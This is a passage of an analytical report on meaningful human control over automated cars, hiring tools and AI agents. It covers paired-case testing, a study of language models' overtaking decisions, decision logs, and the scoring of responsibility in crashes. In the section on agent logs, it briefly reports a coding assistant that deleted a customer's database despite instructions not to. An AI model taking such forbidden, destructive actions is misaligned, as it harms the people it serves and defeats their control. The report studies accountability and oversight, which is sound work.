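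The balance factor does not help here. For weights of 20%, 20% and 60%, the printed formula gives 0.404. The dissertation reports 0.487, which is the result without the division by the second square root. More seriously, *B* depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number and cannot change which path the software chooses. If the cyclist's weight is 0, every path scores 0 and the software cannot rank them. But a designer could give the cyclist 1%, and the software would choose the same path as it would without *B*. The factor would be more useful as a check on designers, for example if a regulator rejected any set of weights with a *B* below 0.5.

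### Testing with paired cases

These scores measure how well a path fits the formulas, not whether the car tracks reasons. The thermometer comparison suggests a more direct test, in which a tester varies relevant reasons and irrelevant features separately.

For the car, the team would build pairs of situations that differ in one respect. In a relevant pair, the difference gives the car a reason to act differently. For example, an oncoming vehicle may be eight seconds away or three, or the cyclist may be an adult or a wobbling child. In an irrelevant pair, the difference, such as the make of a parked car or the cyclist's ethnic origin, should not affect what the car does. Someone other than the developers should decide which differences are relevant, because this is a moral judgement and can depend on the circumstances. The colour of a cyclist's jacket is irrelevant at noon but may be relevant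 at dusk, when a dark one is harder to see.

For each relevant pair, the team writes down beforehand how the behaviour should change. It should choose cases where the reason ought to change the decision. If a lorry is about to pass in the other lane, the car should stay behind the cyclist whether or not the passenger is late, so making the same decision in both cases would not show that the software ignores lateness.

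Suppose the car changes its behaviour properly in 82 of 100 relevant pairs and needlessly in 9 of 100 irrelevant ones. Either figure alone could be misleading. A car that reacted to every difference, including the parked car, might do well on the relevant pairs, and a car that never changed its behaviour would do perfectly on the irrelevant ones. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives 73, but a car that scored 73 and 0 would get the same result, even though it would miss more reasons and never react to irrelevant features.

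An average can also hide an almost complete failure on one reason. If the relevant pairs cover five reasons with 20 pairs each, the 18 failures might all concern children. The car would then respond correctly in every pair for the other four reasons, but in only two of the 20 pairs about children. The team should report each reason separately, and repeat each case if the software's decisions vary from run to run.

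Software engineers call a similar technique metamorphic testing. They use it when they don't know the correct output for a given input but do know how the output should change, or that it should stay the same, when the input changes. The matched interviews proposed earlier for the hiring tool work the same way. The technique suits moral reasons because people who disagree about whether a car should overtake may still agree that it should be less likely to do so when an oncoming vehicle is closer.

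### A published test on language models

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test AI models that take both images and text. The models received a picture of the road and a description of the cyclist scenario, and chose between overtaking and staying behind. Without further guidance, all three models stayed behind in every run. When the researchers added the 13 categories of reasons from the interviews and instructed the models to think step by step or to compare the options, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 overtook in 30 of 30 runs.

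This shows that written reasons can change the decision. It is weak evidence that the model agrees with experts, because the researchers selected the model and prompt that most often produced the answer they attributed to the experts. They then varied the facts of a scene with an oncoming vehicle, over 120 combinations with 30 runs each. A statistical model fitted to the results gave these probabilities of overtaking:

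| Change from the starting case | Probability of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None (oncoming vehicle 1.7 seconds from collision) | 12.4% |
| Oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds from collision | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% (not a significant change) |
| Model asked for a short explanation | 0.2% |

The response to the oncoming vehicle is what tracking requires. The last row shows a failure on an irrelevant pair, since the length of an explanation has no bearing on whether to pass a cyclist. In an earlier comparison using the same scene, with the oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away, GPT-4.1 overtook in 28 of 30 runs when its answer had no length limit and in none when it had to be brief. Suryana and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves the model less room to reason, which may explain the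 effect but does not make it acceptable.

Testers should write down the change they expect before running a test, as the result for the passenger's hurry shows. The researchers expected the hurry to make overtaking more likely, but it made overtaking less likely. Yet one could argue that it should have had no effect, because the experts had given the passenger's wishes the lowest priority. Without a recorded prediction, testers can justify almost any result. The researchers left out newer models because of cost and access, so the experiment is more useful as a method than as evidence about current models.

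### Reasons and their stand-ins

Comparing pairs of cases shows which facts affect the scores in the dissertation's formulas. The driver's score is the same whether the passenger is ten minutes late or ten minutes early, because the formula has no input for lateness. But if the car has been close behind the cyclist for 16 seconds, the driver's score is 0.30 at 11 metres and 1 at 13 metres, even though the passenger is equally delayed. A car could make the passenger miss the meeting by staying 13 metres behind a cyclist for an hour and still get perfect scores from all three people.

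The lane rule has a similar problem. A car in the middle of a 3.5-metre oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over the line, which gives a policymaker's score of 0.705, just above the alarm threshold. The car could stay there indefinitely without that score triggering a new plan. Suryana acknowledges that the formula measures compliance by degree, while the police may consider it all or nothing.

The weighted score therefore responds to stand-ins for reasons. A stand-in can work well if it closely follows what it represents, as the expansion of mercury in a thermometer follows temperature under ordinary conditions. Time spent close behind a cyclist is a much less reliable measure of a driver's delay. Designers can improve a stand-in once they know where it fails, for example by measuring the delay against the planned arrival time. Suryana lists the match between reasons and formulas as an assumption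 and proposes studying whether people feel that a car tracks their reasons. The dissertation's later chapters examine drivers' experiences of existing systems.

### Who sets the weights

Suryana uses equal weights to demonstrate the method and says that real situations will often require unequal ones, but does not say in the dissertation who should choose them. The choice matters because small changes can switch the car from one path to another. In the example above, the car makes the closest pass when the cyclist's weight is between 33% and about 45%, with the rest split equally, and stays behind the cyclist when the weight is higher.

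Some of the weighting is also hidden in the constants. The same 0.2 applies to metres and seconds, so one metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score by about 18%, and one more second of waiting lowers the driver's score by the same proportion. Nobody in the interviews endorsed treating a metre and a second as equivalent, and a team could overlook this even after months of debating the visible weights.

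The experts' ranking doesn't provide weights either, because it shows that the cyclist comes first but not by how much. Most of the experts treated safety as a condition that the car must meet before anything else counts, whereas in a weighted sum, enough saved time can make up for almost any loss of safety. Excluding unsafe paths first and scoring only the rest would be more faithful to the interviews. Suryana's initial formulation comes close to this by setting a minimum score for every person at every moment. But with a minimum of 0.7, the cyclist's formula would rule out any pass closer than 6.2 metres on a road seven metres wide. The simulation avoids this problem by treating the minimum as an alarm, but it loses the protection of a strict limit. A better solution would be to base the minimum on evidence about safe passing distances.

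Suryana's main answer to such worries is transparency. Explicit weights let a regulator check whether a car's choices match its stated priorities without seeing the source code. The regulator could also work backwards from a choice to the weights that might have produced it, which can rule out some weights but seldom identifies the right ones, because a wide range of weights leads to the same path. Even so, a car with explicit weights is easier to criticize than one whose priorities nobody has written down. The names of the people who chose the weights and constants should go into the values hierarchy with the other thresholds.

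### Reasons nobody listed

Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the car with its siren on. The three people's scores don't change, because none of the formulas includes an ambulance, and neither does the balance factor, because it protects only people who already have a weight. The software cannot distinguish a reason that is absent from one its designers forgot. The care robot's software had the same problem, since it treated a situation without a rule as acceptable.

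Suryana says the 13 categories are not exhaustive and that the method can include any number of people. Adding people is mathematically easy, but each one needs a formula, limits and a weight, and every new weight reduces somebody else's. The simulations covered only one car and one cyclist, with no oncoming traffic.

Paired cases can reveal a missing reason. A tester who ran the scenario with and without the ambulance would see that the scores were identical. But the tester has to think of the ambulance first, so teams should ask cyclists, ambulance crews and other people outside the project to propose pairs. They should also investigate every time a driver takes over, because the driver may have responded to a reason that the software lacks.

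## Recording links from system actions to responsible people

The fourth property that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose requires explicit links between a system's actions and the people responsible for them. Suppose an ambulance loses a minute behind a car whose software has no formula for ambulances. An investigator would want to know who decided that the car should score only three people's reasons, whether anyone suggested adding the emergency services, and who approved the software for public roads. Watching the car would not answer these questions, because it would behave the same way whoever had made the decisions.

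### Forward and backward links

For the forward link, anyone who makes a decision with moral implications about the design, deployment or use of a system should be aware at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine carries it out later. For the backward link, others should readily be able to trace an outcome back to the human decisions that led to it.

A system can have one link without the other. If the head of recruitment thinks hard about whom a new pass mark will exclude and writes nothing down, the forward link exists, but nobody can follow the backward one. If a manager approves the pass mark without reading the proposal, an investigator can easily find the manager's name, but the manager did not know what the decision involved.

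A system can also support the forward link while it is running. In an example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, an automated car detects an accident, pulls off the road, and then reminds its driver of the duty to help any victims.

The original tracing condition required only one person to have the proper understanding. The fourth property requires it of, at a minimum, everyone who makes morally important decisions about the system, and also requires a log of those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this is more demanding, but they want others to be able to inspect the links between actions and people. They argue that even if everyone decided responsibly, tracing would fail if nobody could connect an action to the decisions behind it. They also expect the links to encourage people to consider the consequences before they decide.

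Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already described a case that seems to need such records. Before a flight, a pilot should check, or have someone else check, that the aircraft's systems will let the pilot do what they ought to do in an emergency. The pilot has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors for much of this. If one of them failed to do their part, that person may be responsible for an accident instead of the pilot. Without maintenance records, it would be hard to tell who that was.

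### What to record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological log that records human decisions alongside technical events such as training runs and software updates. It has three types of entry for human decisions. An approval authorizes something, a waiver allows a temporary or limited exception to a normal control, and an attestation states that something is true, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each of these entries names the decision's owner and gives the reasons, the versions it applies to, any restrictions and the supporting documents.

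For meaningful human control, the entry should also include what the person had the authority to do and what they did not know. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes tracking both the data that flows into a decision and the effects that follow from it, which is a reason to add later events to the entry. The table shows an invented entry for the interview-scoring tool.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
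| Decision | Raise the pass mark for engineering jobs from 60 to 65 |
| Person and role | Head of recruitment, by name |
| Authority | May change the pass mark, hire reviewers or suspend the tool |
| Information available | Weekly totals and the vendor's account of the scoring; no figures on wrong rejections |
| Reasons given | Recruiters cannot interview everyone who scores 60 or more; hiring another recruiter would cost too much |
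| System version | Scoring model 4.2 |
| Conditions of use | A reviewer examines every proposed rejection; the decision expires after three months |
| Later actions that relied on it | Links to every rejection with a score from 60 to 64 |

The software can fill in the last row as the rejections occur. That row lists the people whose outcome the new pass mark changed, so the head of recruitment could also use it to check whether the decision was good.

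Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can tell from the log, however long it is, whether the system complied. Suppose the employer forbids raising a pass mark without seeing figures on wrong rejections. The entry above shows a breach of this rule, which an auditor could not have found without the row on available information.

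### Tracing one wrongful rejection

In this invented case, the applicant who answered the teamwork question by describing a project she had led receives an overall score of 64 for an engineering job, and the employer rejects her. She complains, and two of the employer's engineers watch her recording and agree that she should have had an interview. An investigator then works backwards through four decisions.

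The review comes first. The log shows that the reviewer saw the recording and an unexplained score, then confirmed the rejection after two minutes. It also shows that the reviewer had hired sales staff but never engineers.

The investigator next checks the pass mark. The applicant would have passed at 60, so the investigator looks up the entry in the table and finds that the head of recruitment raised the pass mark without knowing how often the tool was wrong.

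The score itself can be traced to the training data. The vendor's lead developer had used employees' annual reviews as the measure of a good answer, and the model learned to favour people who smiled and said "we", whereas the candidate had said "I". The vendor's records should show who chose the reviews, what alternatives they considered and whether anyone checked what the model had learned.

Finally, someone at the employer bought the tool under a contract that did not require the vendor to explain its scores. The buyer may not have known about the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why risks stay hidden from those who use AI: suppliers keep what they know confidential, they may not realize that they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when someone combines several suppliers' technologies. In the last case, even if each company kept perfect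 records of its own work, the risk would not appear in any of those records.

Finding a decision in the chain does not show that it made a difference. Ojewale and colleagues accept that their log records the order of events but not their causes. The investigator can test some causes by changing one decision and running the case again. With the same recording and a pass mark of 60, the applicant gets an interview. She might also have got one from a second reviewer who knew engineering and had six minutes, but this is less certain because it involves a different person. To test the choice of training data, the vendor would have to train another model, and nobody can rerun the purchase. The evidence is therefore weaker for earlier decisions, even though they affected many more applicants.

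Outsiders may have to stop tracing much sooner. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, started from the posts a user sees and traced each decision back through the code that the social network X has published for its recommendation system, about 615,000 lines. They found 13 dead ends, where the running code depends on something X did not release. For example, the code contains 30 weights for ranking posts, but all are set to zero by default and the real values are missing. The system also gives extra distribution routes to posts in a table of "evergreen" content, but the release does not show how posts get into the table.

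Most of these dead ends are models, settings or lists, so tracing stopped before it reached a person. Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to missing settings in code that the system no longer uses. An investigator who did not check whether the code was still in use could blame someone for a mechanism that had been switched off. A decision record should therefore give the dates when each setting was in force.

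### Many hands and many things

The applicant's case raises the problem of many hands again, since each of at least four people could say another was responsible. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, notes that the people involved also contribute at different times. They collect data, sell it, process it and write software, sometimes for a purpose quite different from the eventual use. Some of them may have an interest in misrepresenting what they did.

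Coeckelbergh adds a problem of "many things", since machines consist of many parts that affect one another. A faulty sensor may contribute to a plane crash only because of how the flight software responds to it. An investigator then has to find out who was responsible for the sensor, the software and the connection between them, though the connection may have been nobody's job.

Four engineering practices address different parts of these problems:

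- **Requirements traceability** links each requirement to the component that implements it and the tests that check it, as a values hierarchy links it to its purpose. An investigator who finds a faulty part can see what it was supposed to do and who accepted the test results. This helps mainly with many things.
- **A decision log** helps with many hands, especially when people have changed jobs or forgotten what they decided.
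- **An assurance case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. It helps with connections between parts because somebody has to argue that the parts work together. If the argument for the interview tool relies on six-minute reviews, it fails once reviewers have only two minutes.
- **Named sign-off** makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else decided. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends a human owner for every AI agent, who must be accountable in substance and not just on paper. Without that condition, the name may only identify the next moral crumple zone.

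None of these practices combines the records of different companies. For systems of several AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this task to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. For the interview tool, that would probably be the employer, who should agree on the arrangement with the vendor before buying. If the vendor wants to keep its records confidential, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that it share a signed reference to each record and a digital fingerprint of it. If the vendor later has to produce a record, the employer can use the fingerprint to check that it hasn't been changed.

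### Whether investigators can reconstruct responsibility

The most realistic test so far involved a staged accident. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) had drafted a standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder, which stores data on sensors, motors and control decisions. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) then tested such a recorder on a powered suit that helps people lift heavy boxes. Volunteers acted out a warehouse scene in which the wearer, "Paul", scuffled with his supervisor, who fell. Paul then went back to work against his manager's advice, without waiting for another supervisor, and was hurt when a box fell on him. Two investigators who did not know the script inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and examined the data.

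They were highly confident that the suit had lost power while Paul was lifting the box, because all the readings dropped to zero. They could not determine whether Paul had pushed the supervisor. The data showed no arm movement by the suit at the time, but the sensors that measure the wearer's muscles had failed to record anything that day.

The recorder stored no human decisions apart from the wearer's muscle signals. The investigators learned from interviews that Paul had ignored his manager and broken the safety rules. They also recommended a mechanism to stop the suit from freezing under load when the power fails, but the published account does not trace its absence to anyone's design decision. The test supports using recorders to find out what a machine did, but it suggests that finding the people responsible still depends on witnesses, and in a real case the important witness might be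 a developer who has since left the company.

Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, examined what an investigator could recover from the logs of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as databases and email. The study took one sample log in each of six formats and checked for seven kinds of information:

| Information | Formats in which it was fully recoverable |
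|---|---|
| Action taken | 6 of 6 |
| Inputs | 5 of 6 |
| Operator's identity | 5 of 6 |
| What the agent had permission to do | 5 of 6 |
| Policy it was supposed to follow | 3 of 6 |
| State of affairs afterwards | 3 of 6 |
| The model's reasoning | 0 of 6 |

The samples were invented demonstrations that came with Solozobov's software, so these figures are weak evidence of how companies' logs look in practice. But the same pattern appears in a real incident. In July 2025, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a customer's database despite instructions not to make such changes. Solozobov could recover the action and the operator from the public record, but not the policy or the permissions.

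Better logs are technically feasible. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks each of an agent's actions before it happens and writes a signed record, which typically adds about 8 milliseconds. The record is more reliable for identifying the agent than for identifying the chain of people and programs that gave it the task. They also describe a way to hide signals in agents' text so that an auditor without logs can work out which agent wrote what, though not which person was responsible. This method attributed 82–87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but only 22–24% when the researchers had removed all the agents' identifiers.

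Nobody seems to have tested whether investigators can use decision records like the one above to trace an AI system's action to the responsible people. Ojewale and colleagues have built a working prototype, but they leave the question of how auditors would use it to future research. An employer could run a small version of the exoskeleton test by inventing a wrongful rejection, planting its causes in the records and asking an outside auditor to find out who decided what.

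### What a log cannot show

A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log, but it can't show whether the entries were true when written. Ojewale and colleagues use one to protect their log. The software calculates a fingerprint for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later changes an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and an auditor can find the mismatch by recalculating the chain. A person who controls the whole file could still change an entry and recalculate everything after it, so the employer should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider.

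When a log has no entry for an event, it is also hard to tell whether the event did not happen or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. The exoskeleton investigators similarly recommended a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the robot was on, because a row of zeros could mean that the suit had lost power or that the recorder had failed. For the interview tool, the log should record "no review took place" instead of leaving the field empty.

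A signature on a decision record proves at most that someone signed it. If colleagues share passwords, the signer may not be the person named. Nor does the signature prove that the signer read the proposal or understood that they would have to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about untrained commanders, who may not see a weapon's actions as their own even under a strict legal duty.

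### Checking awareness when people decide

After something goes wrong, people may misremember what they knew, so the employer should check what they know when they make the decision. It could do this in several ways, but none seems to have much evidence behind it yet.

The easiest way to check that the person approving a decision understands it is to ask them to write down who might be harmed and what they would say to those people. Coeckelbergh argues that responsibility includes giving reasons to the people affected by a decision, so someone who cannot imagine this conversation may not have understood the decision. But people learn what to write. If ten approvals contain the same paragraph, or a language model wrote them, they are almost no evidence of understanding.

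A response to real cases would be harder to fake. Before raising the pass mark to 65, the head of recruitment could watch ten recordings of people who scored between 60 and 64 and decide whether to reject each one. If they would interview six of the ten, they would have to either reconsider the change or explain why they are going ahead. The record would then contain evidence that they knew what the decision meant for particular people.

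As in the tests of reviewers, an auditor could also plant errors in approval files, such as a test report for the wrong version of the software. This checks whether people read what they sign, but not whether they feel responsible for it. In a short interview a few days later, the auditor could ask them what they decided, what they did not know and who would have to answer for a mistake. Interviews about every decision would be too expensive, but a random sample might be enough to show whether people are signing out of habit.

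### Privacy, volume and blame

The recording of the applicant's face and voice is the most useful evidence in her case, because the investigator needs it to run the tool again, but it is also the most private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests leaving personal information out of incident reports while keeping fuller logs for investigators who need them. The employer would still have to decide how long to keep each recording, and the obvious minimum is the period in which applicants can complain.

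Logs can create sensitive information too. X's code can label posts as politically left, right or neutral, and count how many of each it shows a user. A comment in the code says that the label is only for measurement, and the logging is off by default, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that someone could infer a user's political interests from the counts. Staff have privacy interests as well. A log that times every review could easily be used to rank reviewers by speed. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit trails should not legitimize the surveillance of workers, and they recommend recording who looks at the logs.

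Writing a full record for every decision would take too long. At five minutes each, entries for 450 proposed rejections would take 37.5 hours a week, two and a half times the reviewer's total hours. It makes more sense to write full entries only for the few decisions that affect many people, such as the pass mark, and have the system link each rejection to them automatically. The reviewer would then add only a sentence per rejection. At 20 seconds each, these sentences would take 2.5 hours a week, which would reduce the time for each file from 120 seconds to 100 unless the employer adds hours.

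Logging may lead people to act in ways that protect them from blame, and this is the hardest drawback to measure. If they expect the log to be used against them, they may settle things by phone and record only what is safe for them. Reviewers may also confirm more rejections if they have to give a written reason only when they overturn one. The employer should therefore ask for a reason in both cases, and let people record objections and missing resources. A reviewer who can record that they had two minutes and no engineering knowledge, and that they told their manager so on 3 March, has a reason to keep the log accurate.

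## Scoring control from system descriptions and accident records

If a reviewer notes that they had two minutes and no engineering knowledge, an outside expert could also use that note, together with the system's documentation, to judge how much control anyone had, without interviewing or observing users. Researchers at Delft have developed several ways to make such judgements for road vehicles, and have expressed some of the judgements as numbers.

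### Counting what a driver must be able to do

*Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) counts the demands on a driver at each level of automation. The baseline is someone who has just passed a European driving test. The paper sorts the demands into three kinds, following Rasmussen's 1983 classification. Skills are things a driver does without conscious attention, such as steering. Rules are procedures the driver has learned. "Knowledge" here means working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, such as a skid.

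The researchers found 128 skills in guidelines for driving tests, 254 rules in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and 65 kinds of knowledge in documents on advanced driver training. For each level of automation, they removed those the car takes over and added new ones the driver needs, such as understanding which tasks the car is handling.

| Level of automation | Skills | Rules | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
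| 0: the person drives | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1: the car controls steering or speed | 114–127 | 250–255 | 65–81 |
| 2: the car controls both, and the driver supervises | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3: the car drives, and the driver takes over on request | 43–114 | 66–250 | 34–81 |

The ranges reflect differences between systems. A level 3 car that drives itself only in traffic jams leaves the driver with the same tasks as a level 2 car, while one that can drive almost anywhere leaves little more than checking the oil and tyres. The researchers also give figures for levels 4 and 5, but say these rest mostly on speculation.

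Heikoop and colleagues' table shows where the demands on a driver no longer match what the driver practises, but they do not combine its counts into a score. At level 3, a driver may use only 43 skills on an ordinary trip, but in an emergency the driver can need all 128, including 85 that have gone unused for months. They conclude that designers or control-room operators may be better placed than drivers to meet the tracing condition.

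That conclusion is plausible, but the counts support it less than their precision suggests. They give checking the oil the same weight as emergency braking, and a guideline that divided merging into three steps would add two skills to the total without making driving any harder. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may matter more than others and that they have not tested the framework empirically.

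### The cascade

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, proposed a way to judge whether anyone could answer for a vehicle's behaviour. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, describe its scoring table, the "evaluation cascade". An assessor scores everyone involved on four aspects of tracing:

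- A: exerting operational control
- B: human involvement
- C: ability to understand and use the system
- D: ability to understand one's moral responsibility for it

Each aspect has a six-point scale, presumably from 0 to 5. The assessor takes the highest score any person achieves on an aspect, compares it with the result for the previous aspect, and keeps the lower of the two:

result for an aspect = min(result for the previous aspect, highest score on this aspect)

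The result for D is the final score, a judgement of how far the system meets the tracing condition. It does not cover tracking.

The published example is a type of car, not a particular vehicle or accident. Either a driver or the automated system can drive it. It scored 5 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 2 for D, so its final score was 2 out of 5. Santoni de Sio and colleagues conclude that establishing who or what operates such a car is fairly easy, and that the difficulty is in how people understand the system and their own responsibility.

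Changing one score can have a large effect on the final score or none. If A falls from 5 to 3, the results become 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the final score is still 2. If A falls to 1, the final score is 1. Suppose instead that better training raises C from 2 to 4. The final score stays at 2 if the original score for D, people's awareness of their responsibility, was 2, but rises to 4 if that score was 4 and only C was holding the result down. An assessor should therefore publish the original scores as well as the results, because a result of 2 for D can come from D's own score or from the low score for C.

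The example also breaks the stated rule that only human agents count, since it gives the 5 and the 4 to the car's control system. This may be more than a mistake, because under the rule a car that nobody operates would score 0 for A and therefore 0 overall, however well its designers understood it and accepted responsibility for it. That would contradict the theory, which was meant to allow control without direct operation.

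### Three crashes, judged yes or no

*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) examines three real accidents: a Tesla that hit a lorry's trailer in Florida in 2016, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California two months later. The researchers judged whether each condition was met, without using the cascade or any other scale. They relied on official reports, some of them preliminary, and on press accounts.

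For the Uber crash, the preliminary report said that the car detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before the collision and determined 1.3 seconds before it that it needed to brake. It did not brake, because Uber had disabled emergency braking by the automated system. The operator, who was distracted, used the steering wheel less than a second before the collision and began braking less than a second after it. From this the researchers reason as follows:

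1. A car that is about to hit someone should brake or swerve. This one did neither, so it failed the tracking condition.
2. The operator should have known that others might blame her for a crash. But research shows that people cannot stay alert for long when they only have to watch, so she could not do what the system required of her. She did not meet the tracing condition.
3. The designers knew what the system could not do, since they required a person to monitor it. But companies have used disclaimers to avoid blame, which suggests that the designers did not fully accept their own responsibility. They did not meet the tracing condition either.

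The researchers reach the same verdict in all three cases and extend it to partly automated cars in general. For the police car crash, however, their summary lists the driver's state, the driver's actions and the automation's performance as unknown. The verdict on that driver must therefore come from general research on attention, which the accident mainly illustrates. That research may well justify the verdict, but the verdict then applies equally to every uneventful trip in the same car and cannot help a buyer or regulator choose between two cars of the same type.

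Later evidence would also change some of the individual judgements. According to BTW Media, the US safety board found that the Uber operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds. It named her failure to monitor as the probable cause, but also found that the company had assessed risks inadequately and supervised its operators poorly. One assessor might give the operator a low score for ability, reasoning that watching is an impossible job, while another might say that she could have done it much better without the phone. The findings make it harder to say that the company understood its system. They also involve the operators' managers, and the analysis does not judge these managers separately from the designers.

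### Combining people who each know half

The crash analysis reveals a more serious problem with the cascade. In it, the driver recognizes the responsibility but cannot handle the system, while the designers understand the system but do not accept the responsibility. This is the same gap as between the weapon's programmers and commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's original example. The table turns those judgements into invented scores:

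| | C: understands and can use the system | D: understands own responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Designers | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The cascade takes the highest score in each column before it compares the columns. With 5 for A and 4 for B, as in the published example, the final score is 4 out of 5, which suggests that tracing is nearly complete. But tracing requires one person with both kinds of understanding, and nobody here has both.

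To fix this, the assessor should reverse the order, first taking the lower of each person's scores for C and D, then taking the highest of those results. In this example, the final score would be 1. Anyone who uses the published version should at least check whether the high scores for C and D belong to the same person.

### A formula for control

Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, come closest to a number that software can calculate. They begin with a branching diagram of what tracking and tracing involve. Tracking is divided into the people whose reasons could influence the car, from the driver to society, and the reasons themselves. Tracing has one branch for moral awareness and another for knowledge and capacity, with knowledge divided further into training and experience.

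Most of the diagram is too complex to express in equations, as Calvert and Mecacci say, so they take a few branches and apply them to a car waiting to overtake a cyclist:

control = tracking + tracing

tracking = safety + saving time

tracing = knowledge × capacity

The inputs are distances, speeds, waiting times and past encounters with cyclists. Safety is a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the car's distance from the cyclist and from the centre line, and falls with the car's speed. Knowledge starts at 0.4 and grows with every encounter. Capacity depends on how often the cyclist has swerved into the car's path during overtaking. With the published settings, capacity equals the share of encounters without such a swerve, so 20 swerves in 200 encounters give a capacity of 0.9. The total has no unit or pass mark.

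In the simulation, a car met a weaving cyclist 200 times and had up to a minute to overtake each time. It chose its speed and distance to maximize the tracking score, and left slightly more room after each conflict. As it gained experience, conflicts became rarer and the control score rose.

Part of that rise was guaranteed, because knowledge increases with each encounter whatever happens in it. It is also unclear whose knowledge this is, since the tracing condition concerns a person's understanding, but here the car does the learning. Calvert and Mecacci leave out moral awareness by assuming that the driver or the designers know their role. The model could therefore give a high tracing score to a car that overtakes well even if no one feels responsible for it.

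They acknowledge that the parameters are arbitrary, as is the decision to add tracking and tracing with equal weights, and write that there is no evidence for or against adding them. But there is a conceptual reason not to add them, which is that both conditions are necessary, and a sum lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. A car with 0.9 for tracking and 0.5 for tracing gets the same total, 1.4, as a car with 1.3 and 0.1. If the two scores were multiplied, the first car would get 0.45 and the second 0.13. Calvert and Mecacci multiply knowledge by capacity for the same reason, since neither is useful without the other.

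The formula is also a poor way to judge the car that uses it, because software that chooses its actions to raise the score will tend to score well even where the score misses something important. An assessor would need a separate measure, such as the paired cases described earlier.

### The case for scoring

The researchers mainly want to find where control is weakest before someone gets hurt. In the dual-mode car example, the score drops from 4 to 2 at aspect C, so the manufacturer should work on people's understanding rather than change who operates the car, which would not help. Santoni de Sio and colleagues propose using the method both to evaluate existing systems and to design new ones.

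The best argument for assessing control in advance is probably a hypothetical case in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021). Three trucks follow each other closely on a motorway, with the automation steering the second and third. The first driver swerves around roadworks, too sharply for the second truck to copy. The automation prompts the second driver to take over 1.5 seconds before the truck reaches the roadworks, and the truck crashes. The researchers point out that the driver lacked the capacity to take over even before the accident, although nobody had noticed. They cite a simulator experiment in which 22 professional truck drivers needed 2 to 3 seconds on average to take over, even when they were monitoring the system. An assessor with the design documents and the results of that experiment could have found the problem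 before the trucks went on the road.

Calvert, Johnsen and George, in *Automated Vehicles*, recommend that governments, manufacturers and road authorities look for such gaps together. Without needing numbers, these groups would list the relevant human reasons, check whether the vehicle and the road system take account of them, and then ask who would be responsible for various possible failures. Regulators could require companies to report on this in an action plan, which investigators could consult after an incident.

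Scores are more useful for comparing designs, but the final score alone can hide differences between them. A car that scores 5, 4, 2 and 2 gets the same final score as one that scores 2 on everything, though the second has far more to fix. Publishing all four scores for each person would show the difference. Even a top score would not certify a system. Suryana calls meaningful human control a principle to guide design and "not an end-state".

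### Agreement, arithmetic and hindsight

Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the cascade's scores subjective and do not report whether two assessors would give the same scores. The closest evidence is discouraging, because Suryana's team often disagreed when sorting experts' reasons into levels. In a cascade, disagreement about the weakest aspect matters most. In the published example, the final score stays at 2 whether assessors give A a 3, 4 or 5. But if three assessors give C scores of 1, 2 and 4, and every other score is at least 4, they get three different final scores.

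The cascade's arithmetic is easier to defend than the formula's. On this type of scale, a 4 is better than a 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as good, and a score of 2 out of 5 does not mean that a car is 40% under control. The cascade picks the highest or lowest score, which requires only that the scores be ranked, whereas the formula adds scores, which requires equal steps between them. The cascade does assume that the aspects share a scale, so that a 3 for moral awareness is worse than a 4 for human involvement. That assumption has little support without written descriptions of what earns each score.

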